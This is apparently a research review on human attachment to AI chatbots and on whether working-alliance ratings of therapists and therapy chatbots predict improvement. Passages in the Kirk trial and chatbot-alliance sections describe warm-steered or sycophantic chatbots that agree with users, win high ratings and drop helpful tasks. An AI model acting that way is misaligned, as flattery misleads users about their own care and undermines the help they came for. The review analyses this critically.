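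The therapist's role probably came first because people bring their problems to a general-purpose assistant like Claude, and when a problem is personal, they confide and it responds, much as in therapy. Someone who mainly wants a romance can download an app designed for it. The definition of moderate attachment may also have contributed, because it includes feeling better understood than by anyone else, which is how people often describe a good therapist.

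Most of these users were attached to Claude itself, and a minority to a character they had created. This matters because attachment is a tie to a particular figure. A person can use something as a safe haven without being attached to it, as when people call a helpline and don't mind who answers.

### Separation distress

The studies reviewed in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describe users grieving when companies alter or withdraw a companion, but many of these users may have been vulnerable before they used one. To find out whether a chatbot's behaviour causes such distress, researchers need to randomly assign people to different chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, using a technique that let them adjust how strongly a model seeks a relationship with the user.

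A language model turns text into lists of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers before predicting the next word. Kirk and colleagues looked for a change to these numbers that would make a model warmer. They first assembled thousands of pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message. One was written to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing feelings, claiming experiences the model has never had or showing a personal interest in the user. The other was formal and distant.

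They then trained a steering vector, another list of numbers, to add to the model's own numbers at one of its middle layers. They adjusted it so that adding it made the warm replies more probable and the distant ones less probable, while subtracting it did the reverse. The steered model continues from *a* + λ*v*, where *a* is the model's numbers at that layer, *v* is the vector, and λ sets how much of the vector is added. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold.

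Kirk and colleagues steered their models instead of simply instructing them to be friendly, because users can undo an instruction by asking for a different manner. When the researchers simulated such requests, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned them to one of five doses between −1 and +1. Participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91%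 finished the trial.

The researchers measured separation distress by asking participants every Friday how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Participants with a warm model (λ above 0) gave ratings about 6 points higher on average than those with a cold one (λ below 0). The researchers assigned the models at random, so the warmth must have caused the difference. Participants with warm models also scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood and about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future.

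Separation distress and the other signs of attachment peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also graded 100 commercial models and estimated that the median one released in 2025 behaved like their own model at a dose of 0.28. If that is right, ordinary assistants were already closer to the dose that produces the most attachment than to a neutral dose.

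Over the month, participants enjoyed warm models less but became sadder about conversations ending. After the first conversation, they found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with warmer models. The researchers borrow the distinction between wanting and liking from the study of addiction, where a person can keep wanting a drug after they no longer like it much.

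The comparison with drugs makes the change sound larger than it was. Ratings of how engaging the warm models were fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month, and slightly more than half of the narrowing gap between warm and cold models came from rising ratings of the cold ones. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attached people should feel worst then, but some participants may have been sad that an enjoyable, paid study was ending, which would explain why distress rose even among people with cold models. The difference in distress between people with warm and cold models is therefore better evidence of attachment than the rise over time.

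Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking for the model and their distress at separation rose or fell. About 23% liked the model less over time but became sadder about stopping, a pattern the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who get a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who get a warm model and also discuss personal matters instead of politics. But the classification uses only the direction of each change, so it treats someone who liked the model slightly less the same as someone who came to dislike it and still couldn't stop using it.

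People may describe themselves as sad without caring much, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or spend a few more unpaid minutes saying goodbye. Forty-four per cent chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others (65.6 against 35.9). In a separate group who had talked to the model only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which suggests that politeness only partly explains the behaviour.

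However, people were no more likely overall to say goodbye to warm models than to cold ones, because many also chose to say goodbye to the coldest model. Of those who did, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models. Perhaps they had hoped for a friendlier ending.

The trial provides good evidence that a chatbot's warm manner produces mild separation distress in ordinary adults within a month. However, steering the model to be warmer also made it much more sycophantic, so some participants may have missed its friendliness and others its agreement with them.

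### Secure base

An attachment figure should also make the rest of life easier to face. Nadia might rehearse a difficult meeting with a chatbot, speak up at the meeting because she knows she can talk it over with the chatbot afterwards, and need the rehearsal less each time. None of the trials measured this directly. Their closest measure was of participants' social lives, which should improve if a chatbot gives people the confidence to approach others.

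Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI published another large trial in 2025. As Guingrich and Graziano summarise it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Across all the groups, people became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with others (β = −0.02). Those who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more emotionally, though these associations were also small (coefficients no larger than 0.06).

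Neither result shows that ChatGPT changed anyone's social life. Every participant used the chatbot, so the changes over the month might have happened without it. The researchers set a minimum time but did not control how much longer people talked, and loneliness may have led some people to talk longer.

Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika users with word-game players in a trial and found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or how participants thought their daily task affected their relationships. Participants they classed as psychologically vulnerable reported no greater effects than the rest. Replika users expressed a somewhat stronger wish for company and support than word-game players after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. A chatbot could produce such a wish either by encouraging people to seek others out or by leaving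 them unsatisfied.

Kirk and colleagues found no benefit either. People with warm models ended the month with the same emotional health as people with cold ones, and their social health did not differ significantly (0.04 standard deviations). Right after a conversation, warm models improved people's mood more than cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. Participants who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

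A smaller study had more encouraging results. Chandra and colleagues had 89 people talk to a chatbot about their feelings and relationships every day for five weeks, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. According to Guingrich and Graziano, the first group became more attached to the chatbot but no more dependent on it, and came to enjoy other people's company more. This is roughly what one would expect if the chatbot served as a secure base, although people who enjoy company more don't necessarily seek it more.

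### Why the trials differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, Guingrich and Graziano compared a chatbot with a game, and the MIT and OpenAI researchers compared ways of using the same chatbot. People could be sadder to stop using a warm chatbot than a cold one and still find the warm one easier to give up than a game like Wordle.

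The trials also differed in how small an effect they could detect. With 155 people completing it, Guingrich and Graziano's trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. The effects in the two larger trials were a fraction of that, so the smaller trial could have missed them, though it does rule out large effects on social life over three weeks.

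The studies also measured different outcomes. Guingrich and Graziano asked whether people had kept using Replika, but not whether they missed it. They had also told participants to avoid sharing sensitive information with it, a sensible privacy precaution that may have kept conversations from becoming intimate. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

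Attachment also depends on the technology. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot that worked from scripted rules, seven times in three weeks. Over time they liked it less and told it less about themselves, and they did not come to see it as a friend.

### Attachment anxiety and avoidance

Surveys mostly support the prediction that anxious people become attached to chatbots more readily and avoidant people less readily. Nuo Cheng of Sejong University and colleagues developed a questionnaire on attachment to AI and tested it on 375 people. People with more attachment anxiety scored higher (β = 0.44), and those with more attachment avoidance scored lower (β = −0.53). Both effects are large for a personality trait, but people's tendency to see the chatbot as human predicted their scores more strongly than either trait did.

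Attachment anxiety is also associated with less healthy kinds of use. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey that measured attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to AI, and signs of addiction such as trying and failing to cut back. It also asked whether people agreed with statements like "I think AI is alive." Anxious people may become attached partly because they anthropomorphize AI, since someone who badly wants a relationship has a motive to see a mind in whatever answers them. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more human over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40), but people who were lonelier at the start did not (0.03).

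Loneliness may be a poor guide to who becomes attached. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions. They concluded that users' intimacy with a companion depends on their attachment style and age, and that people who promote companions as a remedy for loneliness overlook this.

Avoidant people may confide in a chatbot without becoming attached to it. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students who used ChatGPT regularly and were in romantic relationships. The secure students described it as an addition to the support they already had. An avoidant student admitted using it as a crutch to avoid being vulnerable with another person. Seven interviews are weak evidence, especially since the students chose their own attachment style from a description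 and none chose the anxious one. But if the pattern is real, it would explain how avoidant people can rely on ChatGPT and still score low on attachment in surveys. Someone who dislikes depending on others may like being listened to without having to give anything back.

Almost all of this evidence comes from cross-sectional surveys, in which people answer every question on one occasion. These surveys cannot show whether anxiety leads to attachment, whether a chatbot that forgets things or changes its manner makes people more anxious, or whether a recent break-up caused both. Asking the same person about anxiety and attachment together also tends to inflate the correlation, because some people agree strongly with everything. Cheng's coefficient might shrink after controlling for distress, as the link with attachment anxiety did in *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*.

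Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated the evidence from 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI and related topics. He rated 16 studies as weaker evidence and six as moderate. A trial like Kirk's could provide stronger evidence by measuring attachment style before assigning people to warm or cold models. If attachment theory is right, warmth should increase separation distress most in anxiously attached people.

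### Whether "attachment" is the right word

Some researchers doubt that any of this is attachment. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found that many studies treat it as a behavioural addiction, using criteria such as tolerance and withdrawal adapted from research on gaming and social media. Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, but it is a serious alternative explanation because withdrawal and separation distress can look the same from outside. A person who is miserable during an outage may miss the chatbot as a companion or just miss the relief it provides.

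Offering users a replacement chatbot would help distinguish attachment from a need for relief, since only an attached person should refuse a replacement that provides as much relief. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes studying people who cannot adapt to losing one particular AI relationship separately from those who depend on AI in general. None of the trials offered participants a replacement, so Kirk's participants might have been content with a different warm model.

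The questionnaires are another weakness. The same editorial describes an AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. Its 15 items measure emotional closeness to the AI, use of it in place of human contact, and respect or moral concern for it. A person could score high on all three without feeling distress at separation or gaining confidence to explore. Using AI in place of human contact is closer to the opposite of having a secure base. Kirk's measure of reliance has a similar problem, since it counts people who acted on the model's advice, which they could do without being attached to it.

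Attachment doesn't seem to require care from both sides, though this is a further objection to calling users attached. *Human-AI attachment* describes a stricter view, which counts a chatbot as an attachment figure only if it provides a safe haven and a secure base, but still accepts that the support goes one way. An infant gives its mother no support in return, and a client isn't supposed to look after the therapist. The lack of reciprocity matters more for comparisons with romantic love, where partners normally take turns as each other's safe haven.

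The strongest reason for caution is that these trials lasted only three to five weeks. Most adults would not call someone an attachment figure after a month of ten-minute conversations. The people most likely to be attached have used the same chatbot for years, and researchers know about them mainly from surveys and their messages to it.

### Which functions chatbots serve, and for whom

Chatbots clearly serve as a safe haven for a substantial minority of people, more often for those in distress. Separation distress is mild in ordinary adults and depends partly on how warm the chatbot is, but it is severe in a small number of heavily involved users. Evidence of closeness-seeking comes mostly from people who chose a companion chatbot themselves. Most people who were assigned one by researchers stopped using it when the trial ended.

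No trial has shown that a chatbot provides a secure base, and the results on social life and wellbeing are mostly null. "Attachment" is therefore too strong a word for what researchers have found in most users. It fits some long-term users much better, including those who build a shared history with one chatbot and fear losing it. People high in attachment anxiety are probably more likely to become attached in this way, but no study has yet followed anxious and secure users from their first conversation to test this.

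## How well the alliance predicts the outcome of human therapy

Clients who report a good working alliance with their therapist tend to improve more. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of studies and found a modest association in almost every kind of therapy, but they still disagree about how far the alliance causes the improvement. Attachment to the therapist is a weaker sign of improvement. It does not in itself make anyone better, and the same is presumably true of attachment to a chatbot.

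### The Working Alliance Inventory

Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg developed the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) in the 1980s to measure Bordin's goals, tasks and bond. It has 36 statements about the relationship, 12 for each component, and the person filling it in marks how often each one is true. Hatcher and Gillaspy later cut it to 12 statements, four for each component, and called the result the WAI-SR, for "short revised". In *Attachment Style of Volunteer Counselors in Telephone Emergency Services Predicts Counseling Process*, volunteers on a crisis line rated their calls on statements such as these:

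- Goals: "We are working towards mutually agreed upon goals."
- Tasks: the caller and I agree on what to do to make things better for the caller.
- Bond: the caller and I "respect each other."

Researchers add up the answers to get a score for each component and a total. Hatcher and Gillaspy recommended answers from 1 to 5, which give a total between 12 and 60. Others kept the original range of 1 to 7, as in *The working alliance in stuttering treatment*, where the total could reach 84. A total of 48 is therefore high on the 5-point scale but the midpoint on the 7-point scale, which is easy to miss when comparing studies.

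Clients usually rate the alliance, but therapists can fill in their own 10-item form, and observers can rate a session from a video or transcript. Clients and therapists often see the alliance differently. In *Working Alliance in Blended Versus Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Treatment*, a trial with 92 depressed patients, client and therapist ratings correlated moderately for tasks (0.41) but not significantly for goals, the bond or the alliance as a whole. One reason may be that a therapist can compare a client with dozens of others, while many clients have never had another therapist.

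### The size of the association

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re, Horvath and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies published between 1978 and 2017, covering more than 30,000 clients. In face-to-face therapy, the average correlation between the alliance and the outcome was 0.278, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. The square of 0.278 is 0.077, so the alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in clients' outcomes. The rest is associated with other factors, including how ill clients were to begin with, what happened in their lives during treatment, and errors in the questionnaires.

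Suppose 200 clients are split at the median by alliance, and again by outcome. If the two were unrelated, about 50 of the 100 clients with better alliances would be in the better half for outcome. With a correlation (*r*) of 0.278, about 59 would be, compared with 41 of the 100 clients with worse alliances. This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, in which case the expected proportion is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, or 0.59.

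The binomial effect size display, a popular way of presenting correlations, would give 64 and 36, but it exaggerates the difference here because it treats each measure as having only two possible values. Even the smaller difference would matter to a clinic that treats thousands of people. It is a poor guide to any one client's outcome, since 41 of the 100 clients with better alliances still end up in the worse half. Many clients in the worse half may have improved, but less than the others.

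The correlation was similar across treatments, from 0.20 in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to 0.28 in interpersonal therapy, and the differences were not significant. It also varied little with who rated the alliance (0.25 for clients, 0.22 for both therapists and observers). It was lower for people with substance use disorders (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15). Most of these figures are a little below the overall correlation of 0.278 because they come from a stricter analysis.

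The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, and the researchers used 39 different alliance measures. Even the most established measures share less than half of their variance, so two studies of "the alliance" may not have measured exactly the same thing.

### How much of the internet therapy was human

For therapy at a distance, Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.275, in 23 groups with 1,178 clients. This result may not apply to chatbots that do a therapist's work, because the researchers did not set out to study software without therapists. They list how each treatment reached its clients, but not how much time therapists spent on it.

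Of the 18 articles, one studied CBT by telephone and another studied anger management by video, both of which are ordinary therapy delivered remotely. The other 16 studied internet-based CBT, in which clients work through lessons and exercises online and a therapist usually writes to them about their progress. In *Role of the Working Alliance on Treatment Outcome*, for example, therapists guided clients through the program. In another of the 16, therapists also rated the alliance, so they must have had some contact with their clients. The figure of 0.275 is best understood as an estimate for human therapists who use a program to deliver part of the treatment.

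Later estimates are slightly lower. *The Alliance-Outcome Relation in Internet-Based Interventions for Psychological Disorders* (Probst, Berger and Flückiger, 2019) reports 0.252 across 18 studies, and a more recent meta-analysis of 20 studies reports 0.20.

Luo, Bugatti and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, came closer to isolating the therapist's contribution. They gave 145 highly educated adults with mild symptoms the same seven-week self-help program, MyCompass. Fifty-seven people used it alone, 44 also exchanged text messages with a clinician, and 44 exchanged recorded video messages. All rated four statements about their alliance with the program.

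In the video group, clients who rated the alliance higher at the start were less depressed and less impaired a month after treatment, and those whose ratings rose faster worried less. In the other two groups, the ratings predicted almost nothing. The alliance may help only when clients can see a person, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers tested 36 associations in small groups and found five that were significant, four of them in the video group, but chance alone would produce about two. They also reported no direct test of whether the associations were stronger with video.

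Other results are mixed. In *Working Alliance in Blended Versus Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Treatment*, higher alliance ratings went with lower depression among patients who saw a therapist in person, but not among those who did part of the treatment online. In *Working Alliance Inventory for Online Interventions-Short Form (WAI-TECH-SF)*, 193 patients' alliance with an online program predicted how much their depression changed, though these patients were also seeing a therapist.

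Clients can also rate the alliance equally highly in two treatments that are not equally effective. *The therapeutic alliance in internet interventions*, a review, found that clients of these programs rated the alliance about as highly as clients in face-to-face therapy do, regardless of how much contact they had with a therapist. The link between these ratings and outcomes was much less consistent. Yet programs with a therapist's guidance typically work better than programs without it, as Haaf, Schefft and colleagues (2024) note in *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention*.

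### Whether early improvement explains the association

Suppose Nadia rates her alliance highly and finishes treatment much less afraid of meetings. The alliance may have helped her, or she may have begun to feel better in the second week and thought more highly of her therapist as a result. She may also be someone who gets on with most people and would have recovered with any therapist.

Researchers can't randomly assign clients to good and bad alliances, because it would be unethical to give a client a bad one on purpose and it's hard to say how to produce a good one on demand. They therefore rely on indirect evidence, starting with whether the alliance or the client's improvement comes first.

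Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation between alliance and outcome of 0.30 when clients rated the alliance near the end of treatment and 0.22 when they rated it in the first five sessions. Some of the association may therefore reflect clients' gratitude for a treatment that has worked. The early correlation is better evidence that the alliance contributes to outcome. At that correlation, 57 of the 100 clients with better alliances would be in the half with better outcomes, instead of 59. In *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy*, a study of post-traumatic stress disorder, ratings after the first session, when treatment had had little time to help, predicted symptoms at the last one.

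Most studies test whether clients with better alliances do better than other clients. A more demanding test is whether the same client has fewer symptoms than usual after a session in which their alliance was better than usual. The two tests can give different results, just as people who exercise a lot may be healthier than others even if nobody feels better the morning after a run.

Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, asked the second question. They analysed the records of 5,350 clients from 17 studies in nine countries, covering the first seven sessions. Clients usually reported their symptoms before each session and the alliance after it. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

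*S*(next session) = β₁ × *A*(this session) + β₂ × *S*(this session) + error

*S* stands for symptoms and *A* for the alliance, both measured against the client's own average. The equation includes this session's symptoms because a client who feels better this week may well feel better next week, whatever the alliance. A second equation predicts the alliance from symptoms.

When a client rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations below their own average. When symptoms were one standard deviation higher than usual before a session, the client rated the alliance 0.148 standard deviations lower after it. Early improvement raises alliance ratings, but better ratings also come before improvement.

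The second effect looks more than twice as large, but it covers a session of about 50 minutes, while the first has to last about a week, so the comparison doesn't show that symptoms affect the alliance more than the alliance affects symptoms. The first effect is still small, although it could build up over many sessions. It was also weaker in the clients therapists most need to help, those with more severe symptoms or a generally poor alliance.

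*The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a review, notes that the recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no influence of the alliance on symptoms. Treatment for this disorder relies on exposure exercises, in which clients repeatedly face what they fear, so the relationship may explain less of the outcome.

### Whether some clients are simply easier to treat

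Comparing clients with themselves also helps with the other rival explanation. If Nadia is easy to get on with, that stays the same from week to week, so it can't explain why one of her sessions goes better than another. A temporary influence still could, such as a kinder manager who leaves her calmer and friendlier for a month.

Researchers have tried adjusting the between-client association for differences they can measure. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, collected 60 samples with 6,061 clients. The original researchers had adjusted for clients' characteristics at the start of treatment, for other processes such as therapists' competence, or for both. The correlation stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without these adjustments. The recorded differences are therefore unlikely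 to explain the association, but the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded differences, such as a client's readiness to change.

Differences in how people answer questionnaires are especially hard to rule out. As *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* explains, each client usually rates only one therapist, so researchers can't tell whether a high score means that the two suit each other or that the client would have rated any therapist highly.

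In *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024) divide the alliance into two parts. The stable part reflects the client's and therapist's general ability to form satisfying relationships. The changing part rises and falls during treatment, for example when a client who expects criticism finds that the therapist takes a complaint well.

If only the stable part predicted outcomes, an alliance score would work like a measure of sociability. It would help a clinic forecast which patients will do well but give therapists no reason to work on the alliance. The session-by-session results suggest that the changing part also matters. The correlation of 0.278 combines both parts, and researchers can't subtract the session effect from it to isolate the stable part, because the correlation covers whole treatments while the session effect covers a single week.

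Some therapists also seem to form better alliances than others, whoever their clients are. In *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) investigated this by comparing studies with different numbers of clients per therapist. Differences between therapists can't explain differences in alliance when one therapist treats everybody, but they can when every client has a different therapist. Across 152 studies, this ratio affected the size of the correlation, even after the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the questionnaire and who filled it in. They concluded that therapists contribute to the association, so easy clients can't entirely explain it. But therapists who are good at forming alliances may also be good at other things.

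*Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful* (Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) tried to show causation using a trial of 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis. They were randomly assigned to CBT, supportive counselling or routine care alone. The researchers combined this assignment with facts recorded beforehand, such as years of education and how long the psychosis had gone untreated, which helped to predict how many sessions people would attend and how good an alliance they would form. They then used the predictable part of each to estimate its effect. This method, called instrumental variables, can remove the influence of unmeasured differences between people.

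They estimated that each extra session lowered symptoms 18 months later by about 3 points with the best possible alliance and raised them by nearly 8 with the worst. For comparison, the two therapies together had lowered symptoms by about 6 points more than routine care. They assumed that the effect of a session changes linearly with the alliance score, which implies that extra sessions begin to help at a score of about 5 out of 7.

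The possibility that therapy with a poor alliance does harm deserves attention, but the estimate depends on a strong assumption. For instance, it depends on assuming that education affects how much people gain from therapy only through the number of sessions and the alliance. This is doubtful because educated clients may also find written exercises easier. Also, 45% of the alliance scores in the therapy groups were missing, and few clients are likely to have given the lowest possible rating.

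The most likely explanation for all these results is that the alliance and improvement strengthen each other, and that the alliance itself contributes less to improvement than a correlation of 0.278 suggests.

### What would have to be true of a chatbot

The association between alliance and outcome would carry over to chatbots only if users' answers about a chatbot meant roughly what clients' answers about a therapist mean. Luo and colleagues used only four questionnaire statements, partly because it makes little sense to ask whether a program seems bored or impatient.

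For these findings to apply to an AI system, its users would also have to be in some form of treatment. Clients in these studies had come with a problem, and researchers measured whether it got better. Someone who chats with an AI companion every evening for fun has no such outcome for the alliance to predict, even if they rate the alliance highly.

For alliance ratings to be as informative about chatbots as they are about therapists, chatbots would also have to disagree with users at times. Flückiger and colleagues describe a man in CBT for anxiety who called his thought diary "damned silly stuff" and wanted the therapist to tell him what to do. The therapist said they needed a common understanding first, and the man turned out to be afraid of what he might find if he looked at himself honestly. Ratings of therapists are informative partly because good therapists negotiate in this way. A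 sycophantic chatbot might have dropped the diary at the first complaint and received a top rating for agreement on tasks without helping the man.

Whether a chatbot can provide the same benefit also depends on how the alliance helps. The alliance may help by getting people to do the difficult parts of treatment. In three studies in the review of obsessive-compulsive disorder, clients' work on their exposure exercises fully accounted for the effect of the alliance. A chatbot could plausibly help in this way, by persuading Nadia to speak at a meeting and asking her afterwards how it went. If the alliance instead helps because another person knows the client and still thinks well of them, it is less clear that a program can replace that person.

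Some parts of the alliance may predict outcome better than others. In internet therapy, Probst and colleagues found a correlation with outcome of 0.28 for tasks and 0.16 for the bond. In *Comparison of the Working Alliance in Blended Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, better scores for goals and tasks were associated with lower depression, but bond scores were not. The bond did predict improvement in the study of post-traumatic stress. Still, a chatbot that is good only at being liked may lack the more useful part of the alliance. In Kirk's trial, warm models made people feel better understood but did not improve their emotional health over the month.

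Finally, a chatbot is like a single therapist with millions of clients. If everyone uses the same version, differences in alliance ratings come largely from the users and how their conversations go, so a correlation with outcome might mostly reflect which people were going to do well anyway. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to versions that differ in how they set goals and explain exercises. Unlike therapists, developers can change one of the chatbot's habits and leave the rest alone, and neither version has to be bad. If the version with the better alliance also produced better results, that would be more direct evidence that the alliance improves outcomes than most research on human therapists has provided.

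## What users' alliance ratings of chatbots show

People who use therapy chatbots rate the alliance about as highly as patients rate their alliance with human therapists. Several research groups have found this with different chatbots, and in two recent studies the people who gave higher ratings also improved more. Researchers disagree about what the ratings mean, because a chatbot that accepts whatever a user proposes may get the highest ratings for agreement.

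### Therabot

The best-known result comes from a trial of Therabot, funded by Dartmouth College, which also developed the chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes 210 adults, recruited through online adverts, who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list, and prompted the Therabot group to use it every day for four weeks. In that group, 95% used it, for an average of about six hours in total, and the group's symptoms fell more than those of the waiting-list group.

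The Therabot group's answers on the WAI-SR averaged 3.59 out of 5, which Heinz and colleagues call similar to scores in ordinary outpatient therapy. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Jacobson says people often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night, and would "almost treat the software like a friend".

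However, the trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist. People on the waiting list had nobody to rate, so the human scores come from other patients in earlier research. People may also judge software by a lower standard. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 28 studies, cites evidence that users expect less of an automated app than of therapy in person. Someone who expects canned advice may be impressed by a reply that would be disappointing from a therapist. When asked directly how similar Therabot was to a real therapist, trial participants gave an average answer of 4.90 out of 7, less than a point above the middle of the scale.

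Alliance scores also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.27 on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. Participants were rating a chatbot backed by staff, who intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies.

### Trials and pilots since Therabot

A larger trial compared 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list. The participants were 995 university students in Israel, aged 18 to 35, with mild to moderate distress, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that Kai reduced anxiety by about two points more than either alternative. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, Kai also alerts human staff, who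 are on call day and night, when a user seems to be at risk.

*Anna vs. Judith* compared two AI therapies for social anxiety disorder, one psychodynamic and one cognitive behavioural. Participants rated the alliance weekly on a short scale. The average ratings were already 22.3 and 21.7 after the first week and rose to 25.1 and 24.2 by the fourth, with no difference between the therapies. Bordin thought that different methods call for different kinds of alliance, so one might have expected the ratings to differ. Four weeks may have been too short, or users may have been responding mostly to what the two programs had in common, such as patience and fluent replies.

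A Guangzhou study, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), came closer to a fair comparison between chatbots and people, although it measured perceived benefit instead of the alliance. Researchers randomly assigned 90 anxious young adults to a chatbot, to trained student counsellors working online, or to no treatment, and told everyone in the first two groups that their therapist was an AI. The chatbot group still reported less benefit than the group treated by students. That suggests human help can seem better even when people don't know it is human. But the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and neither treatment was clearly better than no treatment.

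The most detailed ratings come from a study with no control group. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, an app made by Slingshot AI. Their average WAI-SR total was 44.8 out of 60 after two weeks, 46.0 after four and 47.6 after six. At six weeks, questions about the bond averaged highest (4.09 out of 5) and questions about tasks lowest (3.81). Hull and colleagues describe these scores as comparable to those in traditional psychotherapy, again based on other people's ratings in an earlier study.

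A high goals score may have been easy to get, because participants named their own three main goals when they signed up and Ash only had to accept them.

By the sixth week, 217 of the 299 participants were still completing the symptom questionnaires. The researchers had also excluded anyone who never completed a follow-up, so people who gave up on Ash immediately did not affect the scores. Slingshot AI funded the work. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of the company, one holds shares in it and one has received a research grant from it.

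Hull and colleagues sorted participants by how their symptoms, activity and social support changed, and classed 57% as non-responders. After six weeks these people still rated the alliance at 44.5 out of 60, or 3.7 per question, slightly higher than Therabot's average. Someone the chatbot has barely helped can therefore rate the alliance about as highly as people in human therapy typically do.

Chatbots that weren't designed for therapy may get scores similar to Therabot's. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed about 270 people, who completed a six-question digital version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Their ratings averaged 29.1 out of 42, equivalent to about 3.6 on a 5-point scale. The questions differ from those in the WAI-SR, so the comparison with Therabot is approximate. People who used chatbots more often gave higher ratings (a correlation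 of 0.26), but the survey can't show whether a better alliance led them to use chatbots more.

### Whether the ratings predict improvement

In the Ash pilot, users' alliance ratings after two weeks accounted for 9% of the variation in how much depression had improved by week six, and 11% for anxiety. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.33, a little above the 0.22 that Flückiger and colleagues found for early ratings of human therapists.

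The association was stronger in the Kai trial. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) reports a coefficient of −0.58 between the alliance and symptoms, meaning students with a better alliance ended up with fewer symptoms. This is about twice the size of the correlation in human therapy, but the two are not directly comparable because the researchers used structural equation modelling. This method estimates several relationships at once and often corrects for errors in the questionnaires, which makes coefficients larger. Students with a better alliance also used the chatbot more (0.31). ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes the link with improvement as indirect, so the alliance may have helped partly by keeping students engaged.

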